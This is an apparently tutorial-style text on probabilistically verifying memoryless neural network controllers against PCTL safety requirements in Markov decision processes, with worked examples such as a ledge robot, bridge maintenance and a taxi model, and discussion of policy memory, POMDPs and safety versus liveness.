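# Verifying memoryless neural network policies against temporal safety properties in Markov decision processes

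## The controller, its environment and the question being asked

Probabilistic verification of a neural network controller means calculating how likely the controller is to break a stated safety requirement. The controller acts repeatedly on a system, and chance partly determines the result of each action, as when a robot crosses slippery ground or a hospital orders blood without knowing next week's demand. The calculation uses a mathematical model of the system and gives a probability or a bound on one. This is useful because controllers are often trained by reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and reward and does not guarantee that they will avoid accidents.

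### States, actions and runs

Blood platelets keep for about five days, so a hospital that orders too many throws some away. If it orders too few, it may have none for a bleeding patient. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), named after the verification tool it uses, puts this problem into the form that verification needs. The state describes the situation at one moment and consists of the day of the week, the pending orders and the number of units in stock at each remaining shelf life. The action is the number of units to order. Demand then varies at random, so for each state and action the model gives a transition probability to every possible next state.

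A model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions and a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a given s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. The usual definition also includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and a labelling, which attaches named facts such as "stock empty" to the states in which they hold. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, which is why the platelet model lists pending orders.

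A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy π assigns a single action π(s) to each state s. A stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a available in state s, and the controller samples an action according to these probabilities.

With a policy in place the system produces a run, an alternating sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. (Much of the literature uses the word "trajectory", among others Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.) Two runs from the same initial state can differ, since chance enters at every step. The probability that a run begins in a particular way is the product of the probabilities along it:

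π(a₀ | s₀) · Tr(s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · Tr(s₁, a₁, s₂) · …

Under a deterministic policy every factor π(a | s) on the path equals 1, and only the transition probabilities remain.

### How a network becomes a policy

A policy can be written as a table when there are only a few states, but this soon becomes impractical as the number grows. A companion study of bridge maintenance, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, covers only three bridges and a shared budget, yet its MDP has 156,579 states. A neural network replaces the table with a formula. The bridge network takes in seven numbers, including the condition of each bridge, the money left and the year. It passes them through four layers of 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. It outputs one score for every possible combination of repairs. The network is feed-forward, meaning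 that numbers move through it in one direction and it stores nothing between decisions.

The input can be much longer than seven numbers. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), the network receives 47 numbers describing a patient in intensive care, and its actions are combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

A policy needs a rule for turning the network's scores into an action. The controller can take the action with the highest score, which makes the policy deterministic, or it can convert the scores z into probabilities, commonly with the softmax formula π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b), and sample an action.

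The rule for choosing an action from the network's output is as much a part of the policy as the network's weights, and changing it can reverse the result of a verification. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a network on a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The probability of ever colliding with an object was 0.0 when the player always took the top-scoring action and 1.0 when it sampled actions from the same network's output. Because the query set no time limit, even a small chance of collision that keeps recurring is enough to bring the total to 1, so the second figure doesn't necessarily mean that the sampled policy played badly.

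### Reward and requirement

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a run, E[Σ γᵗ · rew(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. During training, engineers track the average of this sum over recent runs. A high average is good evidence that the controller usually does its job, but it gives no reliable upper bound on the probability of an accident, partly because of what the reward measures and partly because engineers can try so few runs.

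For each year in which all three bridges stand, the policy earns 1 minus its maintenance spending divided by 12 units. Gross found that the trained policy still lets some bridge fail within twenty years with probability 3.55%, although a policy with failure probability 0 exists in the same model. The deterioration rates are invented, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk to real bridges. Gross takes the gap as a sign that the learned policy is suboptimal, but even a policy that maximizes the reward may allow failures. Replacing a bridge costs 4 units, a third of a year's reward, and the final year earns nothing whether or not the bridges stand. In the year before that, replacing a bridge therefore beats doing nothing only if the bridge would otherwise collapse with a probability above one third, a threshold that an owner who cared about collapses would hardly accept.

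Even where reward and safety coincide more closely, average reward is a poor substitute for the probability of staying safe. In a version of the game Freeway, Gross and Spieker gave a reward of 1 for each safe crossing of a busy road. The average reward over 100 training episodes was 0.78, while the exact probability of a safe crossing was 0.7. With a sample of 100, the standard error is nearly 0.05, so chance could explain much of the difference. In another environment, an agent dodges two moving obstacles and earns 100 for every step without a collision. Its average reward was 6,194, or about 62 safe steps. The exact probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84, which would be hard to guess from the average reward.

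CartPole, a standard test in which a cart must keep a pole upright, is a cleaner case because the controller earns a point for every step until it fails, so the reward fully covers the safety condition. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) picked six policies with near-maximal average reward and could verify none of them as safe for 200 steps. Their method can wrongly label a policy unsafe, but they found actual failures for two of the six. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. The policies were decision trees, not neural networks, and the cart's motion involved no chance, but an average over starting positions can hide rare failures in any kind of controller. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*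 (2026) reports a similar pattern in neural policies for CartPole and a simulated quadrotor. Training had converged in every case, but the policies trained by deep reinforcement learning failed verification, and in some scenarios they failed the task altogether.

Such failures go unnoticed because it takes many runs to see one. If a run fails with probability ε, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/ε runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have the same chance of seeing it fall, more than the training took. Uesato and colleagues warned that testing on a smaller scale can give "a false sense of safety". How much this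 matters depends on the requirement. If it allows one accident in twenty runs, a few hundred simulated runs are usually informative, and a failure rate of 12 in 100 million is far below the limit.

Penalising accidents more heavily does not always make a controller safe. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) explains that too large a penalty can keep the controller from exploring enough to learn, while too small a one can leave dangerous behaviour in place. For some tasks, no Markov reward function is adequate. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, including for some tasks defined as a set of acceptable behaviours. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reached the same conclusion for most tasks that combine several objectives or involve sensitivity to risk.

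These theorems still allow rewards to express a crash probability. If a run receives a penalty of 1 when it enters a crash state and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the expected total penalty is exactly the probability of a crash. However, if training combines this penalty with other rewards and maximises the sum, nothing keeps the probability below a chosen limit. Constrained reinforcement learning does limit the expected penalty, but *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a limit does not give a guarantee for each run, and that in practice one can only estimate the expectation from finitely many runs.

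### The verification question

Verification therefore starts from a separate statement of what must not happen. Gross and Spieker list three inputs: an MDP that models the environment, a trained policy, and a requirement written as a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). PCTL formulas put bounds on the probability of events along a run. The question is whether the runs that the policy produces in the model satisfy the requirement. Often the answer is the probability itself, which an engineer can compare with any limit.

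Training has ended, so the policy's weights stay fixed throughout, and nobody is looking for a better controller. Once the policy makes the choices, the model becomes a purely random process, called the induced Markov chain. In the Freeway model, the probability of a safe crossing is 0.7 under the trained policy. Without the policy, the model gives only an upper bound of 1.0.

Much work on neural network verification checks single decisions rather than whole runs. Marzari and colleagues give the example of checking that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead avoids choosing "forward" for every sensor reading close to a given one. Such a check needs no model of the environment, and the tools for it are more mature. However, it cannot establish how a whole run will end, because a policy that is robust at every step may still reach an unsafe state as small errors add up.

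A small example MDP, called the ledge, makes the question concrete. A robot at Start has to get to Goal by a short route that passes a ledge, and it can also wait. If it ends up on the ledge, it can go back or continue.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | short | Goal (0.8), Ledge (0.2) |
| Start | wait | Start (1) |
| Ledge | back | Start (0.9), Crash (0.1) |
| Ledge | push | Goal (0.6), Crash (0.4) |

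Goal and Crash are final, so a run that enters either one stays there. The probability that a run from Start ever enters Crash must be at most 0.05.

Suppose that a network gives "short" the higher score at Start and "back" the higher score at Ledge, and that the controller takes the action with the higher score. One possible run goes from Start to Ledge, back to Start and on to Goal, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. The table does not show directly whether this policy meets the requirement. Going back carries a 0.1 chance of a crash, twice the limit, but the robot must first land on the ledge, and it may land there more than once. Because the robot can return to Start any number of times, infinitely many different runs end in Crash, so they cannot all be listed with their probabilities. Checking single decisions could confirm that the network never prefers "push" at Ledge, but it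 would not give the crash probability.

### Origins of the field

MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s. In *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, Hansson and Jonsson (1994) introduced the logic now known as PCTL, which extends the temporal logic CTL with time and probabilities. Their opening example is the property that, after a request for service, there is at least a 98% probability that the system carries it out within 2 seconds. They interpreted their formulas over Markov chains, which leave no choices open, and gave algorithms whose number of arithmetic steps grows polynomially with the size of the formula and the chain. A fixed memoryless policy turns a finite MDP into a Markov chain, so these algorithms apply to a trained controller once that chain is built.

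Software followed. An ordinary model checker takes a finite model and a temporal logic formula and returns a confirmation or a counterexample, and a probabilistic one can also return a probability. The two that recur in work on learned policies are PRISM, whose version 4.0 Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker described in 2011, and Storm, which Dehnert, Junges, Katoen and Volk presented in 2017. PRISM's modelling language has become a common format that Storm also accepts. If the numbers 0, 1 and 2 stand for Start, Ledge and Goal, the action "short" takes up one line of it:

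`[short] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=1);`

Neither tool could readily take a neural network as input. Researchers trained policies in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments whose states, actions or rewards often did not match those of any formal model. Existing methods for verifying neural policies, such as Bacci and Parker's (2020), had to encode the network itself, so they depended on its architecture and size. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connected reinforcement learning to model checking with a tool that queries the network for its action in each state the policy can reach and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. One of its first examples was Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice to fetch a Frisbee and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, the policy still fell into the water with probability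 0.18. The first version of COOL-MC treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most probable action, a simplification that Gross and Spieker removed in 2024.

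## What makes a policy memoryless

A policy is memoryless if it behaves the same way every time the system is in a given state, whatever happened before. More precisely, it must assign the same probabilities to the actions after any two runs that have reached the same state (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). COOL-MC queries the network once for each state that the policy can reach, which is enough only if the policy is memoryless.

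Whether a policy is memoryless depends on both the network and the model's definition of a state. A feed-forward network stores nothing between decisions, but the software around it may store a lot of information.

### Classes of policy

In the most general case, a policy can use everything that has happened so far. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) defines a policy as a function that maps the run so far, s₀ a₀ s₁ … sₙ, to a probability distribution over the actions available in sₙ. A policy is history-dependent if this distribution depends on the states or actions before sₙ.

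A finite-state controller keeps only a summary of the run. It has a finite set N of memory nodes and starts in one of them. In node n and system state s, an action mapping α(n, s) gives the probability of each action. After action a, the update δ(n, s, a) gives the next node. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, describes such a controller as a Mealy machine (a finite-state machine with outputs) and a memoryless policy as one whose machine has a single memory state.

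The robot on the ledge from the previous section can have a policy of any of these classes:

| Class | What the choice depends on | Example at Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless deterministic | Current state | Always go back |
| Memoryless stochastic | Current state and a new random draw | Go back with probability 0.7, push with probability 0.3 |
| Finite-memory | Current state and memory node | Go back on the first visit, push on later ones |
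| History-dependent | Whole run so far | Push if the robot has waited more often than it has gone back |

The last example needs a count that can grow without limit, so no finite set of nodes is enough for it.

Being deterministic and being memoryless are separate properties. The robot that goes back once and then pushes is deterministic, but it has to remember one bit. A robot that tosses a coin on every visit to Ledge is memoryless. If it instead tosses the coin once, at the start of the run, and keeps to the result, it needs memory to store that result. If both coin-tossing robots go back on their first visit to Ledge, then on a second visit the one that stored its result is certain to go back again, while the one that tosses every time goes back only half the time.

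Some policy names in the literature misleadingly suggest memorylessness. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) gives "Markov strategies" as the usual name for policies that use a step counter, which may act differently in the same state at different times. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies "distributional memoryless" strategies, whose choices depend on both the current state and the current probability distribution over states. Under a fixed policy, the step number determines that distribution, so these strategies can also act differently over time.

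### Moving the memory into the state

A policy with memory becomes memoryless in a larger model, whose states are pairs (s, n) of an original state and a memory node. The transition probabilities of the larger model are

Tr′((s, n), a, (s′, n′)) = Tr(s, a, s′) if n′ = δ(n, s, a), and 0 otherwise.

The system moves as before, and the memory follows its update rule. The new model has at most |S| · |N| states. If each state contained the entire run so far, every policy would be memoryless, but the model would have infinitely many states and a model checker could not enumerate them. How much of the past a policy uses is therefore what matters in practice.

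Networks that play Atari video games are a common borderline case. As Carr and colleagues note, some of them take a series of recent frames as input at each step instead of using a recurrent architecture. If the input is four frames, the network has no memory, but the surrounding software stores the three previous frames. This helps in a ball game, where one frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. Adding the ball's velocity to the model's state doesn't make the policy memoryless, because two runs can reach the same position and velocity with different earlier frames, for instance if the player's bat has moved differently. The state has to include the three earlier frames, and the model needs a rule for filling the gaps at the start of a run. With |Z| possible frames, this could multiply the number of states by |Z|³, though a policy usually reaches far fewer combinations.

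Input normalisation is a source of memory that is easier to overlook. Training software often subtracts a running mean from each input and divides by a running standard deviation. If the engineer freezes both when training ends, they are constants and the policy is memoryless. If they keep changing in use, the same state can produce different inputs to the network. For example, if a hospital has 10 units of platelets in stock, the network receives (10 − 8)/2 = 1 when the running mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, but −1 when the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is the same. Making this policy memoryless without freezing the statistics requires adding to the state the mean and standard deviation of every input and the number of readings behind them. That number grows at every step, so the enlarged model has infinitely many states. Freezing the statistics is much simpler, but the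 engineer must then verify the policy with those exact values.

A policy that depends on a countdown timer is still memoryless if the timer is part of the state. The state in the bridge model includes the year, so a memoryless policy can stop repairing near the end of the twenty years. If the controller stores the count outside the state, the number of steps left must be added to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most H + 1 for a deadline of H steps. A controller that counts upwards forever would need infinitely many values, unless only a repeating part of the count matters, as with the day of the week in the platelet model. Randour points out that a counter up to N takes N + 1 memory states in a Mealy machine, although a programmer would consider it trivial. The number of memory states is therefore a poor measure of a controller's complexity, but a model checker that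 enumerates states still has to go through all of them.

A language model can also serve as a policy. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, write such a policy as π(s) = O(f(I(s))), where the encoder I turns the state into a prompt, the language model f returns text, and the parser O reads an action from that text. The model builds up text while it writes an answer, but every state gets a new prompt and nothing remains from earlier calls. Gross and colleagues also control the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Without a seed reset before each call, the random number generator's internal state would carry over between calls. Treating each answer as an independent random draw would then give a memoryless stochastic policy instead of a deterministic one.

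If the software keeps the conversation, the same state can appear with a different transcript and lead to a different action. The state then has to include whatever part of the transcript goes into the next prompt. Even with a length limit, there are far too many possible transcripts to enumerate, although a deterministic model in a small task may produce only a few. A log in the prompt has the same effect. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses such a log in a different task, where a language model writes the weights of a policy network over several rounds. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each repair prompt includes a record of the previous rounds.

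### When memory gives no advantage

Memoryless policies are easier to verify, and for reachability, an important class of requirements, the best of them perform as well as any policy with memory, though being memoryless could make a policy worse for other requirements. Take a finite MDP in which the policy sees the full state, and let T be a set of target states. Let v(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching T from s that any policy can achieve or approach, with unlimited memory and randomness allowed. A single memoryless deterministic policy attains v(s) from every state s, which *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes as a classical result.

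The requirement is that a run eventually enters T, with no deadline or other condition. If a run reaches s without having entered T, the Markov property ensures that its earlier path does not affect its prospects, so v(s) is the same for every history.

It follows that v(s) = 1 for states in T, and that for all other states

v(s) = max over a of Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one of them attains the maximum in each state. Call it a best action. The policy sees the state, so it can use a fixed table of best actions.

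Not every such table works. On the ledge, let T contain only Goal. Waiting always leads from Start back to Start, so it gives v(Start) = 1 · v(Start) and counts as a best action, but a robot that always waits never reaches Goal. The same problem can arise in any end component, which is a set of states within which a suitable policy can keep the run forever and move it from any state to any other. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) shows that all states of an end component have the same maximal probability of reaching the target, so an action that keeps the run among them counts as a best action even if repeating it never reaches the target.

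The remedy is to choose, in each state outside T with v(s) > 0, a best action that has some chance of bringing the run one step closer to T, where distance is the fewest steps in which best actions alone can reach T. Such an action always exists. If best actions could never lead from s to T, every successful run from s would include an inferior action. In a finite model, there is a smallest amount by which an inferior action lowers the best achievable probability of success, so every policy's success probability from s would stay below v(s) by a fixed margin. This contradicts the definition of v(s).

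Under the policy chosen in this way, T can be reached from every state with v(s) > 0. Because the model is finite, the run therefore reaches, with probability 1, either T, where v is 1, or a state from which success is impossible, where v is 0. Best actions leave the expected value of v unchanged at every step, so the probability of reaching T equals the value of v at the initial state.

For safety, the goal is to minimise the probability of reaching a set of bad states. The argument is shorter here because a policy can circle outside the bad states forever without harm, so any table of minimising actions is optimal. On the ledge, the robot that always waits has crash probability 0, which memory cannot improve. Gross uses the same result for "until" requirements, such as avoiding collisions until the robot reaches its goal, and compares a particular network's probability with the best achievable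 in the model. The theorem guarantees nothing about a trained network, which may be far from the best memoryless policy.

### Tasks and deadlines that need memory

Memoryless policies can be insufficient when success depends on more than entering a set of states. Suppose a robot moves between three cells, Left, Middle and Right. From Middle it can go left or right, and from either end it can only return to Middle. It moves deterministically and sees which cell it is in. Its task is to visit both ends.

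A deterministic memoryless policy makes the same choice at Middle every time, so the robot visits one end repeatedly and never the other. The robot can instead toss a fair coin at Middle. The probability that its first n choices are all the same is 2 · (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the robot visits both ends with probability 1. Randour gives a similar example in which the controller has to return to two places infinitely often, and a coin can also replace one bit of memory there.

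The coin is less useful if there is a deadline. In three steps from Middle, the robot can go to one end, return, and go to an end again, so it chooses a direction twice. If it goes left with probability p each time, it visits both ends with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. A policy with one bit of memory that goes left first and right second always succeeds.

This is consistent with the theorem, because "both ends visited" is not a fact about the robot's current cell and so does not define a set of target states. If the state also records which ends the robot has visited, the task becomes reaching a target set, and a memoryless deterministic policy is again sufficient. To include the deadline, the state must also contain the number of steps left.

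A deadline alone can make memory useful. Suppose the robot on the ledge has four steps to get from Start to Goal. If it always goes back from Ledge, it succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.944. If it always pushes, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The best policy goes back on the first visit to Ledge, when three steps remain, and pushes on the second, when only one step remains and going back would leave no time to reach Goal. It succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.9656. A memoryless policy cannot match this by choosing randomly at Ledge, since every mixture of the two actions does worse than always going back.

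Randomness cannot replace memory in general. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) finds that it can for certain requirements on long-run averages, but not for energy requirements, which say that a running total such as a battery level must never fall below zero. A long streak of unlucky tosses could empty the battery. Memory cannot always replace randomness either. Suppose, in a version of another of Randour's examples, that Left and Right are final and the policy must reach each with probability at least 1/2. Every deterministic policy goes to just one of them, however much it remembers, but a policy that tosses a fair coin once to choose between them satisfies both bounds.

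The theorem also requires the model to be finite. If there are infinitely many actions and action k succeeds with probability 1 − 1/k, policies can get arbitrarily close to certain success, but no policy attains it.

### When several states look alike

So far the policy's input has been the full state, but a controller that relies on sensors often receives only part of it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set Z of observations and a function O that gives each state s an observation O(s). A memoryless policy then maps each observation to probabilities over actions, so these probabilities must be the same in all states that share an observation. For example, the taxi prompt that Gross and colleagues use contains the taxi's position and fuel level but not the passenger's location, which is also part of the state.

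A memoryless policy that observes only part of the state is no harder to verify than one that observes all of it. Its choice depends on the observation O(s), which is determined by the state s, so the policy still assigns fixed action probabilities to every state. If the sensors add independent noise at each step, averaging over the noise also gives fixed probabilities, and a deterministic network then acts as a stochastic policy. The verifier still needs a model with full states, even though the network receives only observations.

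A memoryless controller may perform worse than one with memory. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an example with a five-state POMDP. Three of the states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, produce the same observation, "blue". The policy can choose "up" or "down" and has to reach s₃ with probability at least 0.9. If it always chooses "up" when it sees blue, it reaches s₃ with probability only 1/3. A controller with two memory nodes meets the requirement by choosing "up" the first time it sees blue and "down" the next. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give sample runs that show why this helps. In one, "up" leads straight to s₃, but in another it leads to a second blue state, from which "down" leads to s₃.

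The figure of 1/3 is for a policy that never chooses "down", so it doesn't by itself show that a randomized memoryless policy would fall short. A smaller example shows that randomized policies can fall short too. Suppose states A and B look alike to the policy, and the run starts in A. "Up" leads from A to B, "down" leads from B to the goal, and the wrong action in either state leads to a trap. A memoryless policy that chooses "up" with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A policy with two memory nodes can succeed every time, and so can a memoryless policy that can tell A from B.

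The effect can also be large in more realistic models. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a satellite that has to avoid other objects. It can switch between 36 orbital paths but has only a rough reading of its position. A controller with five memory states had a higher probability of avoiding close encounters than a memoryless one. In the trajectories they show, it switched paths 4 times, while the memoryless controller switched 17 times. Both controllers came from an optimisation method that isn't guaranteed to find the best controller of either kind, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of memory exactly. The added memory raised the number of states from about 36,000 to 350,000.

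For a POMDP, the counterpart of the full state is the belief, which is the probability of being in each state given all observations and actions so far. A policy that acts on the belief is memoryless if the belief counts as the state, but there can be infinitely many beliefs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Checking a given controller with finitely many memory nodes is much easier, because the pairs of states and nodes again form a finite Markov chain. A recurrent network is harder to verify mainly because it has a vector of real numbers in place of the nodes.

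## Safety requirements written in temporal logic

Plain English is precise enough to require that the ledge robot crash with probability at most 0.05, but it becomes ambiguous when a requirement involves order or time. For example, "The taxi must keep a fuel reserve until it has finished its jobs" leaves it unclear whether a taxi that keeps its reserve but never finishes has broken the rule. Temporal logic removes such ambiguities by building requirements from a few operators with exact definitions.

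### Labels and path operators

The model's labelling L gives each state s a set L(s) of labels, or named facts, that hold there. In the ledge example, the labels start, ledge, goal and crash each hold in the state of the same name. In larger models, a label or a condition on the state's variables usually covers many states. In Gross's taxi model, "passenger ∧ fuel < 4" holds whenever the taxi is carrying a passenger and has less than 4 units of fuel. A formula can refer to a state only through such facts, so if a single label "crash" covers both a scrape and a fall, no formula can allow one and forbid the other.

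Path operators turn labels into statements about a whole run. The table applies them to the run Start, Ledge, Start, Goal, Goal and so on. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

| Operator | Condition on the run | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| X a (next) | a holds in the next state | X ledge is true |
| a U b (until) | b holds at some point, and a holds in every state before it | ¬crash U goal is true, ¬ledge U goal is false |
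| F b (eventually) | b holds now or at some later point | F goal is true |
| G a (always) | a holds now and at every later point | G ¬crash is true |
| F≤k b | b holds within k steps | F≤2 goal is false, F≤3 goal is true |

"Eventually" is a special case of "until", since F b means the same as true U b. "Always" can be defined from "eventually", since G a means the same as ¬F ¬a. "Until" and "always" also have step-bounded forms, U≤k and G≤k.

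Neither an until formula nor an "eventually" formula places any condition on the run after b first holds. Gross checked six networks that all completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. When the model required three jobs, two of the networks completed all three with probability 0. Both failed only after the second job, when the original formula no longer applied.

### PCTL on a Markov chain

A path formula is true or false of one run, but a Markov chain can produce many runs. PCTL bridges the gap by bounding the probability of the runs that satisfy a path formula. Its grammar has state formulas Φ and path formulas φ. In the version that Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, use, with step-bounded until added and one further operator left for later, it reads:

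Φ ::= a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈q(φ)

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

Here a is a label, q is a number between 0 and 1, and ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >. A label holds in a state s if it belongs to L(s), and "not" and "and" have their usual meaning. P⋈q(φ) holds in s if the probability that a run starting in s satisfies φ meets the bound ⋈ q. A chain satisfies a formula if the formula holds in the chain's initial state.

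P≤0.05(F crash) means that the probability that the robot ever crashes is at most 0.05. P≥0.95(¬crash U goal) means that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches Goal without crashing on the way. Leaving out the bound gives a query for the probability itself, such as P(F crash). PCTL does not formally allow such queries, as Gross notes, but model checkers answer them.

Three policies for the ledge robot give the following results:

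| Policy | P(F crash) | P≤0.05(F crash) | P(¬crash U goal) | P≥0.95(¬crash U goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, then back from Ledge | about 0.024 | holds | about 0.976 | holds |
| Short, then push from Ledge | 0.08 | fails | 0.92 | fails |
| Always wait | 0 | holds | 0 | fails |

The two formulas are equivalent for policies that choose "short", because the robot's probabilities of ending in Goal and in Crash then add up to 1. A robot that always waits never reaches either state, so it meets the crash bound with a crash probability of 0 but violates the until formula.

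The taxi requirement becomes P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2), so a taxi that never finishes breaks the rule. Gross checked this requirement on the six networks. A language model had written them only to complete two jobs. Four satisfied the requirement. The other two always finished both jobs, but had probability 0 of keeping the fuel reserve until then.

PCTL also allows one probability bound inside another. The formula P≤0.05(F P≥0.1(F crash)) means "with probability at most 0.05, the robot ever enters a state from which it crashes with probability at least 0.1". Under "short" and "back", Ledge is such a state, since going back alone carries a 0.1 risk of crashing. The robot reaches Ledge with probability 0.2, so the policy fails this formula even though it meets the plain crash bound.

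One reason to impose this stricter requirement is that the model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate argue that telling a robot trained in simulation to avoid risky states as well as unsafe ones may protect it against a simulator that understates the risk. If going back from Ledge failed with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the overall crash probability would rise to about 0.07 and exceed the bound, but a policy that avoids Ledge would be unaffected.

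### Safety and liveness

For a single run, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. G ¬crash is a safety property, because a run that has entered Crash has violated it whatever happens next. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. F goal is a liveness property, because a robot that has waited for a thousand steps could still set off and reach the goal. These definitions cover every possible sequence of labels, including those the model cannot produce, so F goal is not a safety property even though the robot in the ledge example can never leave Crash.

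The "until" operator U combines safety and liveness. A run can violate ¬crash U goal by crashing before it reaches the goal, which gives a bad prefix, or by never crashing and never reaching the goal, which doesn't. The weak until formula a W b holds if a U b holds or if a holds forever. The formula ¬crash U goal is then equivalent to (¬crash W goal) ∧ F goal, a safety property combined with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs can be split in this way. A deadline removes the liveness part, because a run that has not reached Goal after ten steps already has a bad prefix for F≤10 goal.

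A probability bound needs a different definition of safety, because no single run can violate it. Katoen and colleagues consider the tree of all runs with their probabilities. They call a requirement a safety property if, for every Markov chain that violates it, the tree up to some finite depth already shows a violation that no continuation can undo. P≤0.05(F crash) is a safety property in this sense because, if the crash probability exceeds 0.05, finitely many finite runs into Crash already have a total probability above 0.05. For the policy that pushes, the run Start, Ledge, Crash is enough, because its probability is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

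If ≤ is replaced with <, a property can be violated without any finite part of the tree proving the violation. For example, suppose a chain stays in its initial state with probability 0.2 at each step and moves to each of two final states, b and c, with probability 0.4. It reaches b with probability exactly 0.5, which violates P<0.5(F b), but the probability of reaching b within any finite number of steps is below 0.5.

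P≥0.95(¬crash U goal) is neither a safety nor a liveness property under this definition. A rule proved by Katoen and colleagues gives its safety part as the same formula with weak until, P≥0.95(¬crash W goal). On the ledge, a run fails the weak until only by crashing, so this formula is equivalent to the crash bound. The always-waiting robot satisfies the safety part and fails only the liveness part. The distinction also affects which tools are available, because most abstraction techniques preserve safety properties but not liveness properties.

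### Probability bounds, "never" and impossibility

A probability bound is much weaker than "never". If a robot has a 0.05 chance of crashing on each trip and makes twenty independent trips, it crashes at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The bound applies to one run from the initial state, so whether 0.05 is acceptable depends on whether a run models a single trip or the robot's whole working life.

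The strictest bound on crashes is P≤0(F crash). On a Markov chain with discrete states, this means that a crash is impossible, because any run that crashes does so after finitely many steps, and every finite path the chain can take has positive probability. For the same reason, as Katoen and colleagues note, P≥1(G a) is equivalent to the non-probabilistic statement that a always holds on every run.

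The equivalence does not hold for "eventually". Under "short" and "back", the robot could alternate between Start and Ledge forever. The probability of n such round trips is 0.18ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the endless run has probability 0 although each of its steps is possible. P≥1(F (goal ∨ crash)) therefore holds, even though not every run ends in Goal or Crash.

A computed probability of zero or one may also be inexact, because model checkers such as Storm often work numerically. Gross set each threshold 0.0001 below the best achievable probability to allow for this error. Searching the chain for a path to Crash shows whether a crash is possible at all, without numerical error.

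### Requirements about the past

Suppose the robot must never visit the ledge twice. The label "ledge" cannot express this, because it holds on the first visit as well as the second. The verifier can add a monitor, a small automaton that updates its own state from the labels along the run. Here it counts visits to Ledge from 0 to 2, then stays at 2.

The verifier then pairs the monitor with the Markov chain, as the previous section paired a controller's memory with the MDP. The chain moves with its original probabilities, and the monitor updates its count from the labels of each new state.

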